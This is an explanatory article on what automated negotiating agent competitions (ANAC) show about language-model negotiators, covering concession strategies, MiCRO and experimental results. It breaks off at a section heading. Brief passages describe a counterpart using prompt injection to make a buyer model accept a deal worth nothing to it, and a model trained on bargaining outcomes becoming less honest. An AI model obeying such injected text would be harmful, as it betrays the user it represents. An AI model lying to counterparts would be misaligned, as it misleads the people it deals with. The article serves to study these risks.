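# What automated negotiation competitions teach about the robustness of language-model negotiators

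## How negotiating agents work and what the competitions test

Automated negotiation is bargaining in which a computer program chooses the offers for at least one of the parties. *Challenges and Main Results of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2019* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2020) dates the field's beginnings to the 1980s, when electronic commerce took off, and its formal treatment to the 1990s. Researchers have mostly written programs that only bargain. Since 2010 they have entered these programs in ANAC, a yearly tournament in which the entries bargain with one another and the organisers rank them by the deals they obtain.

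Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now negotiate too, although they were not built for it. Their habits come from general text and general training, and a page of instructions is enough to make one act as a buyer or a seller. Some of them will face opponents that try to exploit them. ANAC's seventeen editions show which strategies win, which lose heavily to a clever opponent, and how much an agent gains by working out what the other side wants. How far these results apply to language models depends on how closely their situation resembles the one in the competition.

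### The rules of a session

ANAC's main league uses the alternating offers protocol. One party makes an offer, and the other accepts it, makes a counteroffer or walks away. They take turns until one accepts or leaves, or time runs out. *Evaluating practical negotiating agents* (Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues, 2013), which analyses the 2011 competition, explains that the organisers chose this protocol because it is simple and widely used by both game theorists and designers of practical agents.

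The parties bargain over a set of issues, and each issue has a list of possible values. An outcome assigns one value to each issue, and the domain is the set of all outcomes. In the 2011 final, the smallest domain had one issue and three outcomes, and the largest had eight issues and 390,625 outcomes.

Each party's preferences are represented by a utility function, which assigns every outcome a number from 0 to 1. The simplest kind is additive. It scores each issue separately, multiplies each score by a weight that reflects how much the issue matters to the party, and adds the results.

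U(ω) = w₁v₁(ω₁) + w₂v₂(ω₂) + … + wₙvₙ(ωₙ)

Here ωᵢ is the value that outcome ω assigns to issue i, vᵢ is the party's score for that value, and the weights add up to 1. An additive function can't represent interactions between issues, such as when a buyer values fast delivery only if the goods come assembled.

If the talks fail, each party receives its reservation value, the utility of having no deal. Accepting a deal worth less than that is individually irrational, since the party would have done better to leave.

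Negotiations have a deadline, and in many scenarios a discount factor also makes an agreement worth less the later it is reached. If an agreement is worth U at the start, a discount factor of d reduces it to U × dᵗ, where t is the share of the available time that has passed. With d = 1, delay doesn't reduce the value. With d = 0.424, the harshest discount in the 2011 final, an agreement worth 0.7 at the start is worth 0.46 halfway through and 0.30 at the deadline. That year, the two agents shared three minutes of real time, so neither could tell how many offers would fit in. The rulebook for the latest season, ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026), sets a known number of rounds instead, so an agent can plan for its last turn.

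Both parties know the domain and the deadline, but not each other's utility function. In 2011 an agent didn't even know at the start how its counterpart ranked the values of any single issue, and it had no probability distribution from which to guess. The 2026 rules keep the reservation value private as well. In both years the rules also barred agents from carrying anything over from earlier meetings. In 2011 the organisers started a fresh copy of each agent for every session and forbade it to store data on disk or use the internet. An agent therefore has to infer what it can about its counterpart from the moves in that one session.

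This kind of secrecy can prevent worthwhile trades, and no strategy can remove that risk entirely. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) traces the theory from John Nash's bargaining solution of 1950 and Ariel Rubinstein's alternating-offers model of 1982 to Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite's impossibility result of 1983. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each keep their valuation private, no trading rule can in general guarantee that every worthwhile trade goes through, unless an outsider puts in money. A negotiation can therefore fail even when the agents are well designed.

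### A buyer and a seller

A very small domain can illustrate most of what happens in a negotiation. A buyer and a seller have to agree on price (low, middle or high) and delivery (fast, normal or slow). The buyer scores the values of each issue 1, 0.5 and 0 in that order, and the seller scores them 0, 0.5 and 1, so their preferences are opposed on both issues. The buyer cares more about price, with weights of 0.7 on price and 0.3 on delivery, while the seller cares more about delivery, with weights of 0.4 on price and 0.6 on delivery. Both have a reservation value of 0.3.

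Low price with slow delivery gives the buyer 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7 and the seller 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The same sum for all nine outcomes gives:

| Price | Delivery | Buyer | Seller | Pareto-efficient | Compared with no deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Fast | 1.00 | 0.00 | Yes | Worse for the seller |
| Low | Normal | 0.85 | 0.30 | Yes | No gain for the seller |
| Low | Slow | 0.70 | 0.60 | Yes | Better for both |
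| Middle | Fast | 0.65 | 0.20 | No | Worse for the seller |
| Middle | Normal | 0.50 | 0.50 | No | Better for both |
| Middle | Slow | 0.35 | 0.80 | Yes | Better for both |
| High | Fast | 0.30 | 0.40 | No | No gain for the buyer |
| High | Normal | 0.15 | 0.70 | No | Worse for the buyer |
| High | Slow | 0.00 | 1.00 | Yes | Worse for the buyer |

Two people who don't know each other's priorities might well split the difference on both issues, agreeing on a middle price with normal delivery, and get 0.5 each. Both would do better with a low price and slow delivery, because each concedes the issue that matters less to them. Unlike the even split, this deal is Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other outcome would be better for one party without being worse for the other.

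Efficient deals can divide the value differently. Middle price with slow delivery is also efficient, but it gives the seller 0.8 and the buyer only 0.35. A standard way to choose between efficient deals is the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the outcome with the largest product of the two parties' gains over their reservation values. That product is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 for low price with slow delivery and 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 for middle price with slow delivery, so this rule favors the first. The seller still prefers the second, and the buyer, who can see only the buyer's column of the table, does not know that the seller would accept the first.

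### Bidding, modelling and accepting

Most programs written for this setting have the same three parts, which *Decoupling Negotiating Agents to Explore the Space of Negotiation Strategies* (Baarslag, Hindriks and colleagues) calls the bidding strategy, the opponent model and the acceptance condition. The bidding strategy determines how much to demand at each point and how fast to concede, or move to offers worth less to the agent. The opponent model estimates how much utility the counterpart would get from any outcome. The acceptance condition determines whether to accept the current offer.

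When an offer arrives, the agent records it and updates its opponent model. The bidding strategy then collects possible counteroffers that are worth about the same to the agent and uses the opponent model to choose among them. Finally, the agent uses its acceptance condition to decide whether to accept the counterpart's offer or send its own. Preparing the counteroffer first, even though the agent may never send it, allows rules that compare the two offers, such as accepting any offer worth at least as much as the one the agent is about to make.

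Suppose the buyer's strategy currently calls for a deal worth about 0.7. Low price with slow delivery is worth 0.7 to the buyer, and middle price with fast delivery is worth 0.65, so the buyer has little reason of its own to choose between them. The seller strongly prefers the first, which is worth 0.6 to it. The second is worth only 0.2, less than the seller would get with no deal. If the seller has so far conceded on price but insisted on slow delivery, even a crude opponent model will lead the buyer to propose the first.

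Looking at an agent's parts separately also helps explain its results. An agent may predict its counterpart's preferences very well and still score badly because it concedes too quickly, and a tournament average combines both effects. To separate them, Baarslag and colleagues rebuilt agents from the 2010, 2011 and 2012 competitions so that their parts could be swapped. Most of the 21 agents they examined could be rebuilt this way, and they recombined the parts into new agents that outperformed the originals.

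### ANAC from 2010 to 2026

ANAC grew from seven teams at its first edition in 2010 to 24 in 2015. *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, 2010–2015* (Baarslag, Aydoğan and colleagues, 2015) describes how the organisers made the task harder every year. They added deals that lose value over time in 2011, outside options in 2012, learning across domains in 2013, large and complex domains in 2014, and negotiations among more than two parties in 2015. Leagues for bargaining with people and for the board game Diplomacy followed in 2017, and leagues for supply chains and the party game Werewolf in 2019. Early entrants wrote their agents for Genius, a Java platform that also stored old agents and scenarios for later comparison. The competition now runs on NegMAS, which takes agents written in Python and can run Genius agents through a bridge. *[COMP25] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition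 (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 850 participants over all editions up to 2025, when 42 teams took part.

The 2026 competition, which ended in August, had three leagues. In the main one, the Automated Negotiation League (ANL), programs bargained one to one and earned part of their score by misleading each other about their preferences. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* (2026) lists 32 teams in the official running. In the Supply Chain Management League, each agent runs a factory and negotiates with several suppliers and customers at once to maximize its profit. The Human-Agent Negotiation League sets agents against people and, according to ANAC's *Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026), gives awards for the deals an agent gets and for how its human partners rate it. ANAC (2026) has announced a fourth league for 2027, in which an agent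 and a person will team up against a third party.

The scoring has kept its basic form since the beginning. Every agent meets every other in a round robin, across many scenarios, and its score is an average over all those sessions. In the 2011 qualifying round, 18 agents made 153 pairs. Each pair played each of 18 scenarios twice, once on either side, which came to 5,508 sessions, and the organisers ran the whole tournament three times. The best eight then had two weeks to improve their agents before a final on changed scenarios. The score for a deal was its discounted utility in 2011. In 2026 it was the "advantage", the share of the possible gain over the reservation value that the agent secured:

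advantage = (U(deal) − reservation value) ÷ (highest possible U − reservation value)

On that measure, the buyer scores (0.7 − 0.3) ÷ (1 − 0.3) = 0.57 and the seller 0.43 when they agree on a low price with slow delivery. If they split both issues, each scores 0.29. An agent's scores are averaged over the opponents that entered, so its rank depends partly on which opponents those were.

### Language-model negotiators

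A language-model negotiator is an agent in which a large language model chooses the offers, the words or both. In the simplest version, a prompt tells the model its side, its goal and the value of its alternative to a deal. At each turn, the model reads the conversation so far and writes a reply that contains an offer. Offers written in prose are hard to score, so some researchers keep the formal offers separate from the messages. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* reports 15,000 negotiations run this way, in which five leading models faced each other as both buyer and seller and a program could record every offer, acceptance and rejection without interpreting the text.

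Such experiments have come to resemble ANAC in format. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a competition in which entrants wrote prompts instead of code, and the resulting agents held about 120,000 negotiations. ANAC, meanwhile, has moved towards language models. Its *Call for Submissions* (2026) for the human-agent league lets entrants write a program, assemble one from bidding, modelling and acceptance components, or modify a language model's prompts. The call also provides for an optional qualifying round against language models that imitate people with different personalities.

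Even in similar tournaments, the agents communicate differently. An agent in ANAC's main league communicates only through offers, while a language model also explains, flatters and threatens, and its counterpart can do the same to it. The words themselves affect the outcome. *Advancing AI Negotiations* found that warmth, dominance and planning, which negotiation researchers had long studied in people, affected results even when both sides were machines.

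A competition agent's behaviour is also designed, with a concession rule that its developer wrote and can look up in the code. A language model's way of bargaining is largely a by-product of training for other things, and it may suit the task poorly. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) cites earlier evaluations in which leading models often broke basic principles of rational negotiation, gave in to adversarial pressure and lost track of their goals over several turns. Those evaluations date from 2023 and 2024, and the models in them are long out of date. But *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) still found that models with an accurate picture of the other side's preferences did not reliably use it to get better deals.

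A language model can also make a different offer on another run with the same prompt and history, because it normally draws each word from a probability distribution. Competition agents may also use randomness, which is one reason organisers repeat their tournaments, but their programmers decide where to use it. In a language model, randomness can affect anything, including whether the model respects its own limit.

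Language-model negotiators are also less varied than ANAC agents. ANAC requires each entry to be developed independently, so an agent meets dozens of different designs. Firms that let language models bargain choose from a handful of leading models, and both sides may use the same one, as in a sample negotiation in *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) where Claude Sonnet 4.6 plays both parts. A weakness in a popular model therefore affects everyone who relies on it. A counterpart can also buy access to that model and practice against it beforehand, which no ANAC entrant can do with a rival's unpublished program.

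The last difference is that a language model can treat a counterpart's message as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. An ANAC agent receives an offer as data, such as a price and a delivery date, and the offer cannot rewrite the agent's strategy. A language model receives its user's instructions and the counterpart's messages as text in one sequence. Developers mark which text comes from whom and train models to respect the marks, but this training is not fully reliable.

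### Three kinds of adversarial counterpart

"Adversarial" can describe quite different kinds of behaviour, and the example of the buyer and the seller shows why the distinction matters. Suppose the seller wants the middle price with slow delivery, a deal worth 0.8 to the seller and 0.35 to the buyer.

The seller may simply bargain hard, repeating the same offer until the deadline so that the buyer must choose between 0.35 from accepting and 0.3 from no deal. The seller has not lied or broken any rule, and at that point it is rational for the buyer to accept. Many ANAC agents have bargained this way. In language-model experiments, the hard bargainer is usually another model given a stubborn role. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested buyers against a seller that refused nearly all offers, one that begged, and one that hurled insults.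 As the buyer, GPT-5.4 earned a reward of 0.380 against the begging seller and −0.001 against the one that refused nearly all offers. The second result does not necessarily mean that the model bargained badly, because such a seller leaves little for any buyer to gain.

The seller may instead mislead the buyer about its preferences or alternatives. It could invent another customer who has already agreed to the middle price, so that the buyer thinks the low price is out of reach and stops asking for it. The deal is again 0.35, but this time the buyer could have had 0.7, because the seller would have settled for 0.6. In ANAC's main league, an agent can deceive only through its choice of offers. A language model can also lie outright, and may learn to do so without being asked. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, training a small model on bargaining results alone made it a stronger and less honest negotiator.

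The seller may also attack the model itself. It sends a text that the buyer's model mistakes for an instruction from its own user, and the model accepts a high price with slow delivery, a deal worth 0 to the buyer. A buyer that checks every offer against a known reservation value would never accept this deal because of the seller's stubbornness or lies about its own position, since neither changes what the deal is worth to the buyer. But an attack can get past the check if the model itself performs the check. The competitions provide little evidence about such attacks because the 2026 rules disqualify agents that exploit bugs in the code.

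### When a finding carries over

A competition finding applies to language models if the conditions that produced it also hold for them. Similar results alone don't show this, because they can have different causes. For example, a program may do badly against a stubborn opponent because it misjudged the time left, while a language model may do badly because it learned to be accommodating. Fixing the program's timing would not suggest a way to fix the language model.

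ANAC's rules show most of the conditions behind its findings: private preferences, a deadline, no memory of earlier meetings, opponents designed by different people, and offers made without words. A language model that buys supplies for a firm may share only the first two, which matters more for some findings than for others. Advice on when to concede requires private preferences and a deadline, and could well still apply when agents also use words. There is much less reason to expect a ranking of strategies by average score to hold in a market where half the agents run on one model, because the ranking requires a similar mix of opponents.

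Each finding gets one of four verdicts. It "carries over" if its conditions hold and any experiments on language models agree with it. It "carries over with changes" if the mechanism is the same but free text, variable output or another of the differences changes the size of the effect or the advice that follows from it. It "does not carry over" if a condition it needs is missing. It is "untested" if the answer depends on an experiment that nobody has run, even if the analogy is plausible.

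## Concession: how fast to give way, and to whom

Every bargaining program needs a rule for how fast to lower its demands. If it never lowers them, it gets a deal only if the other side gives in completely, and if it lowers them at once, it gives away more than the deal required. ANAC entrants have based this rule on elapsed time, the counterpart's concessions, or both.

### Conceding by the clock

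A time-dependent strategy fixes in advance how much utility the agent demands at each moment. In their analysis of ANAC 2011, Baarslag and colleagues use the standard formula:

demand(t) = Pmin + (Pmax − Pmin) × (1 − t^(1/e))

Here t is the share of the available time that has passed, Pmax is the demand at the start, and Pmin is the demand at the deadline. On each turn the agent proposes an outcome worth about that much to itself. The number e sets the shape of the path. With e below 1 the strategy is a Boulware strategy, which holds out for most of the session and gives way near the end. With e equal to 1 it concedes steadily, and with e above 1 it gives most of its ground away early. If Pmin is 0 and Pmax is 1, the demands are:

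| Share of time passed | Boulware (e = 0.2) | Steady (e = 1) | Early conceder (e = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Some entrants conceded in steps instead of along a curve. BRAMAgent, a 2011 finalist, demanded 93% of its maximum utility for the first minute of a three-minute session and 85% for the next minute and a half. It then demanded 70% until five seconds before the end, when it dropped to 20%.

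The buyer from the earlier example has a reservation value of 0.3, a natural choice for Pmin. Its demand falls to 0.7, the value of a low price with slow delivery, after 18% of the time with e = 2, 43% with e = 1 and 84% with e = 0.2. Conceding late gives the seller more time to concede first, but the deal is worth less to the buyer if it loses value while the parties wait. Under the harshest discount of the 2011 final, the same deal would be worth 0.48 to the buyer at the 43% mark and 0.34 at the 84% mark.

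A purely time-dependent agent also concedes to Pmin by the deadline whatever the counterpart does, so a counterpart that suspects this only has to wait.

### Conceding in return

A tit-for-tat strategy responds to a concession with one of similar size. De Jonge (2022), in *An Analysis of the Linear Bilateral ANAC Domains*, notes that such a strategy cannot take full advantage of a counterpart that concedes too much, but is hard to exploit.

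Matching an opponent's concessions is difficult when preferences are private, because neither side can see how much the other has given up. Suppose the seller has been asking for a high price with slow delivery and now drops to the middle price. The seller loses 0.20 in utility and the buyer gains 0.35. If the seller had kept the high price and offered normal delivery instead, it would have lost 0.30 and the buyer would have gained only 0.15. A buyer that matches the gains it can see would concede more than twice as much in return for the lower price as for the faster delivery, even though the lower price was the smaller sacrifice for the seller.

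The Nice Tit-for-Tat Agent, another 2011 finalist, dealt with this by estimating the counterpart's preferences and looking for replies that would suit both sides, aiming for the Nash bargaining solution. When the counterpart made an offer worse than its last, the agent treated it as a mistake and waited for a better one instead of retaliating.

### What the 2011 competition rewarded

The 2011 final used eight scenarios, one submitted by each finalist. A complete round robin took 448 sessions. Baarslag and colleagues later ran it 30 times on a computing cluster, and the scores below come from those runs.

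HardHeaded, from Delft University of Technology, won with an average score of 0.749. Its demand followed a pre-set function of time, and it used a simple opponent model only to choose among offers it valued about equally. In scenarios with a discount, it began as a Boulware agent and later conceded faster. Gahboninho, which adjusted its toughness to what it learned about the counterpart, won the qualifying round and came second in the final with 0.740. The other six agents were well behind.

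To see how toughness related to results, Baarslag and colleagues calculated a concession rate for each agent:

concession rate = (1 − m) ÷ (1 − f)

In this formula, m is the lowest utility the agent asked for itself in any of its offers, and f is the utility it would get from the counterpart's favourite outcome. The rate is 0 for an agent that only ever offered its own favourite outcome, and 1 for an agent that offered the counterpart's favourite outcome or something even worse for itself. In the example, the seller's favourite outcome is worth 0 to the buyer. If the buyer's
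 worst offer for itself was a low price with slow delivery, worth 0.7, its concession rate is (1 − 0.7) ÷ (1 − 0) = 0.3. The rate measures only what an agent offered, not what it was willing to accept.

Each agent then bargained with two simple opponents. One conceded steadily, following the formula with e = 1. The other was a Hardliner, which demanded its best outcome throughout. For comparison, five simple strategies also bargained with both opponents, and the table includes three of them.

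| Agent | Average score in the final | Conceded to the steady conceder | Conceded to the Hardliner |
|---|---|---|---|
| HardHeaded | 0.749 | 0.041 | 0.622 |
| Gahboninho | 0.740 | 0.219 | 0.907 |
| IAMhaggler2011 | 0.686 | 0.419 | 0.987 |
| AgentK2 | 0.681 | 0.232 | 0.435 |
| TheNegotiator | 0.680 | 0.071 | 1.000 |
| BRAMAgent | 0.680 | 0.141 | 0.642 |
| Nice Tit-for-Tat Agent | 0.678 | 0.169 | 0.876 |
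| ValueModelAgent | 0.617 | 0.239 | 0.667 |
| Boulware (e = 0.2) | not entered | 0.162 | 1.000 |
| Steady (e = 1) | not entered | 0.414 | 1.000 |
| Early conceder (e = 2) | not entered | 0.571 | 1.000 |

Against the steady conceder, agents that conceded less tended to get higher utility. The concession rate accounted for 86% of the variation in the agents' utility, and HardHeaded, the winner of the final, conceded less than any other finalist. The relationship is partly due to the comparison strategies, one of which made random offers. Among the finalists, those that conceded less to this opponent did not always rank higher. TheNegotiator conceded almost as little as HardHeaded but finished in the middle of the field, while IAMhaggler2011 conceded the most and came third.

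Against the Hardliner, agents that conceded more did somewhat better, but concession rate explained only 20% of the variation. The Hardliner accepts only its own favourite outcome, so an agent that moves 60% of the way and stops gets no deal, just like one that never moved. The purely time-dependent strategies gave the Hardliner everything, since their demands fell to the minimum at the deadline. Baarslag and colleagues point out that surrender may be sensible within a single session, because a poor deal is better than none, but may still hurt an agent in a tournament, where it gives points to a rival.

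Tough agents did badly when neither side gave way. In the Energy scenario, where the parties' interests strongly conflicted, HardHeaded never reached a deal with a copy of itself and scored zero. The official ranking left out sessions between copies of the same agent, but ValueModelAgent, which came last, had the same problem in sessions that counted. It never accepted an offer worth less than 0.7 before discounting, and in Energy no outcome gave both parties that much. It averaged 0.037 there, compared with 0.637 for HardHeaded, but had the highest score of any agent in the Grocery scenario. HardHeaded's strategy worked because most of the other finalists eventually adapted to its demands. The game-theoretic analysis of the same results favoured Gahboninho.

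### MiCRO, the smallest possible concession

De Jonge designed a strategy that is slow and reciprocal at once, and that avoids the problem of measuring the counterpart's concessions by not measuring them. He called it MiCRO, for Minimal Concession in Reply to new Offers. It works as follows:

1. Before the session, the agent lists all outcomes from best to worst for itself.
2. On each turn, it counts how many different offers it has made and how many different offers it has received.
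3. If it has not made more than it has received, it is ready to propose the next outcome on its list. Otherwise, it repeats one of its earlier offers, chosen at random.
4. It accepts the counterpart's latest offer if that is at least as good as the lowest offer it is currently willing to make.
5. It never proposes or accepts anything worth less than its reservation value.

The agent needs only a ranking of the outcomes and has no opponent model. It treats any offer it has not seen before as a concession, even one that looks worse than the last, because the counterpart may have given up something that the agent cannot see.

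If the buyer and the seller both use MiCRO and the buyer starts, the session goes like this:

| Turn | Party | Offer | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buyer | Low price, fast delivery | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Seller | High price, slow delivery | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | Buyer | Low price, normal delivery | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| 4 | Seller | Middle price, slow delivery | 0.35 | 0.80 |
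| 5 | Buyer | Low price, slow delivery | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 6 | Seller | High price, normal delivery | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| 7 | Buyer | Middle price, fast delivery | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| 8 | Seller | Low price, slow delivery | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 9 | Buyer | Accepts | 0.70 | 0.60 |

At turn 6, the seller rejects the deal the two will eventually make, because it is worth 0.60 to the seller and the next outcome on its list is worth 0.70. Two turns later, the seller reaches that deal on its list and proposes it. The buyer accepts because its own next offer would have been worth 0.50 to it. They reach the Nash bargaining solution although neither has learned anything about the other's priorities.

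The same rule can also prevent a deal. If the stubborn seller repeats the middle price with slow delivery until the deadline, a MiCRO buyer makes two different offers, receives no new offer in return, and repeats those two until time runs out. The buyer ends with 0.30 instead of 0.35. The seller loses far more, getting 0.30 instead of 0.80, but this helps the buyer only if the seller learns from it.

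De Jonge tested MiCRO against the top agents of four earlier competitions. It had the highest average score against the agents of 2013 (0.68 to the next agent's 0.65) and 2018 (0.667 to 0.654), and tied for first with the best agent of 2019. Against the 2012 agents, it came first when sessions between copies of the same agent counted and tied for first when they did not. Some of these opponents were tested in settings they were not designed for, since the 2018 agents had been written for three-party negotiations and the 2019 agents for incomplete information about their own preferences. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa, 2025) reports that MiCRO later entered the competition itself, finishing ninth in 2022 and second of 15 in 2023.

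De Jonge concluded that the test domains were too easy, not that negotiators should use MiCRO, which he intended as a benchmark rather than for practical use or for bargaining with people. Two MiCRO agents move down their lists at the same pace, so they meet at an outcome that ranks about equally high for both. In the example, that outcome is low price with slow delivery, which is third on the buyer's list and fourth on the seller's. Such an outcome may not divide the gains well. If one party's utility drops steeply from one outcome to the next and the other's hardly drops at all, the first party gives up much more utility in the same number of steps. In the ANAC domains, however, the meeting point happened to be close to the Nash bargaining solution. In 29 of the 35 domains De Jonge checked from 2012 and 2013, the lowest utility to which MiCRO would concede was within 0.1 of the Nash value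 for both parties.

This weakens MiCRO's record as evidence for reciprocal concession in general, but it doesn't affect the narrower finding that MiCRO reaches deals with copies of itself. Two copies always reached a deal within 80 seconds, even in the large Energy domain, where two copies of HardHeaded always failed. Both strategies concede slowly, but each new offer from one MiCRO agent leads the other to make a new one.

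Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues measured what MiCRO's toughness costs in failed deals. They extended it to three-party talks, where the agent now matches whichever counterpart has made the fewest new offers. If it matched the most active one, two MiCRO agents could keep conceding in response to each other while a stubborn third party collected the benefit. They then ran it against the winners of three earlier competitions:

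| Agent | Share of sessions with a deal | Average utility when there was a deal | Average utility overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiCRO | 92.6% | 0.875 | 0.814 |
| AgreeableAgent2018 | 98.3% | 0.817 | 0.805 |
| PonPoko | 89.6% | 0.881 | 0.796 |
| Atlas3 | 99.0% | 0.765 | 0.758 |

MiCRO failed to reach a deal in about one negotiation in 14, compared with one in 60 for AgreeableAgent2018. MiCRO's better terms in the deals it did reach only just made up for this, and the difference between the two overall averages may be due to chance.

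### Language models and the opening offer

Researchers have to infer a language model's concession pattern from its offers. Much of this work concerns the opening offer. In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) had pairs of identical models haggle over the price of one item in 100 games. The seller's cost varied between 20 and 40 and the buyer's valuation between 60 and 80, and the seller always made the first offer. The researchers rescaled each price so that 0 was the seller's cost and 1 was the buyer's valuation. On this scale, the opening offer strongly predicted the final price, with a rank correlation of about 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

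Ríos and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, the human tendency to stay close to the first number mentioned. The correlation probably exaggerates the effect, because each game's opening and final prices are rescaled against the same cost and valuation. They also found that sellers tended to open at round numbers, especially 50, whatever their costs. If every seller opened at 50 and every game ended at 45, the opening could not explain any difference between games, yet the rescaled prices would still rise and fall together.

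*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply contracts, found a correlation of 0.911 between opening and final quantities across all games in which buyers opened. This figure is misleading because most of it reflected a difference between two types of buyer, which opened at different quantities and also ended at different ones. Within the two types, the correlations were only 0.349 and 0.310. Sellers' openings were weaker predictors, with an overall correlation of 0.164 for quantity.

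Experiments that change the opening directly are better evidence. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) varied the initial price and which side spoke first. Both changes moved the average deal price, and buyers paid less when they opened. The opening seems to matter, though less than a correlation of 0.9 suggests.

How boldly a model opens depends in turn on what it knows. *Used Car Salesbots?* analysed every offer in 1,600 negotiations in which one or both sides knew the other's reservation price. When both sides knew it, only 5 to 7% of opening offers were beyond what the other side could accept. When only one side did, 66% of uninformed buyers and 71% of uninformed sellers opened beyond that limit. These uninformed agents then conceded more than agents did when both sides were informed, but their opening offers were so extreme that their last offers were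 still better for themselves. Their informed counterparts also conceded more, and their last offers were worse for themselves than when both sides were informed. Knowing the other side's limit seems to have led the models to make more reasonable demands, to the disadvantage of the party they represented. This fits Cosentino and colleagues' finding that models do not reliably use knowledge of the other side to get better deals.

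### Early, uneven and inconsistent concessions

Early language models often conceded without getting anything in return. *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024) includes a negotiation between two copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra in which the seller had a cost of $1,000 and the buyer a limit of $1,100. The seller opened at $2,000. The buyer replied that the price was too high but made no counteroffer, and the seller cut its price to $1,500, explaining in its private notes that it wanted to show willingness to negotiate. A MiCRO seller would have made at most one minimal concession and then waited for an offer. This readiness to concede had advantages across the experiment, as the models traded in about 92% of the cases where a trade was worthwhile, usually near the midpoint between the seller's cost and the buyer's limit.

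*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compared small OpenAI models with people in a negotiation where any price between $225,000 and $235,000 was acceptable to both sides. When the parties could exchange only numbers, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.04 on an index of how rigidly a negotiator holds its position, while people scored 0.60 to 0.65. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.71 as a seller. Both models revealed their reservation prices early when selling, and a seller that has already named its lowest price has nothing left to concede, so the 0.71 is weak evidence of firmness. People typically settled near the midpoint of $230,000.

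The best evidence on pace comes from the tournament of five leading models in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*. The most successful models opened far from their limits, conceded in measured steps and took their time. The top model got the largest share of the gains and reached deals most often. The most accommodating profile had the smallest share and the fewest deals when it played the buyer.

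The paper attributes the advantage to price discrimination, or getting different prices from counterparts with different limits. A seller that starts high and comes down slowly can sell to an eager buyer at a high price and still make a deal with a reluctant one later, whereas a seller that drops to a low price straight away charges both the same. Boulware agents in ANAC benefit from the same mechanism. The five models compared differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot prove that pace caused the results, but it contradicts the idea that a model must be accommodating to close deals.

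Language models also concede less steadily than programmed negotiators. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, a GPT-4o-mini buyer withdrew its own concessions by offering a price and then lower ones. MiCRO returns to earlier offers too, but it will still accept any deal at least as good for itself as the worst offer it has made. A seller facing the GPT-4o-mini buyer cannot count on it to accept a price it has already offered.

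The language of the conversation can change how fast a model concedes. *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* (2026) ran the same negotiations in English and Korean. Buyers made nearly the same opening offers in both languages, but in Korean sellers then conceded much more and buyers slightly less, so the two sides ended closer together. Strong urgency in the instructions shortened the talks by about one turn. Deng and colleagues had earlier found that a sentence telling the model it was busy and wanted a quick deal made it bargain as if it had more to lose from delay. Neither the language nor the urgency would affect a coded agent unless its programmer had provided for it.

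Models differ in their habits, and the same model can be strong in one role and weak in the other. Ríos and colleagues had six models play 120 games in each role, with a cost of 40 for the seller and a valuation of 60 for the buyer. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was the second-best seller but a poor buyer, Gemini 2.5 Pro did well in both roles, and GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both. Newer releases have replaced all of these models, so the ranking has little value today. The spread still matters to anyone who chooses a negotiator by general benchmarks, because GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini were close on those benchmarks and far apart in these games.

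More reasoning before each message helps with some parts of the task. *The Price of Thought* (Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues, 2025) compared models with reasoning on and off. In the English version of Deal or No Deal, a game about dividing a set of items, reasoning raised GPT-5's score from 32.3 to 87.9 out of 100 and Claude 4's from 90.1 to 94.4. Across all games and languages, GPT-5 gained 31.4 points at almost four times the cost.

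These scores do not measure hard bargaining. Each model played against a copy of itself. In half of the Deal or No Deal games, the two sides were told to maximise their joint total, and in the other half the score depended on whether the deal was efficient, regardless of who got more. The score also fell when a model broke the rules. Reasoning helped the models finish their games and find good trades, but Hakimov and colleagues did not measure whether it made them concede more slowly.

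*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) reports a tournament in which language models competed directly against coded and trained strategies in a simulated freight market. Shippers and carriers bargained over prices, with six turns each, before a matching procedure decided who would work with whom. Some of the coded strategies opened ambitiously and then conceded in steps that shrank by a constant factor. Nine language models of 1 to 72 billion parameters faced the two strongest non-language strategies. One of these optimised its expected result, and the other imitated a stronger policy's offers. The language models did significantly worse in 32 of 36 comparisons and significantly better in none.

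That result is weak evidence about today's leading models, which are much larger, and it reflects both bargaining skill and success in the matching. One model closed almost no deals because its answers took longer than the 90-second limit. Another, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, earned the highest average profit of any shipper, though the margin was not statistically significant.

### Whether slow, reciprocal concession carries over

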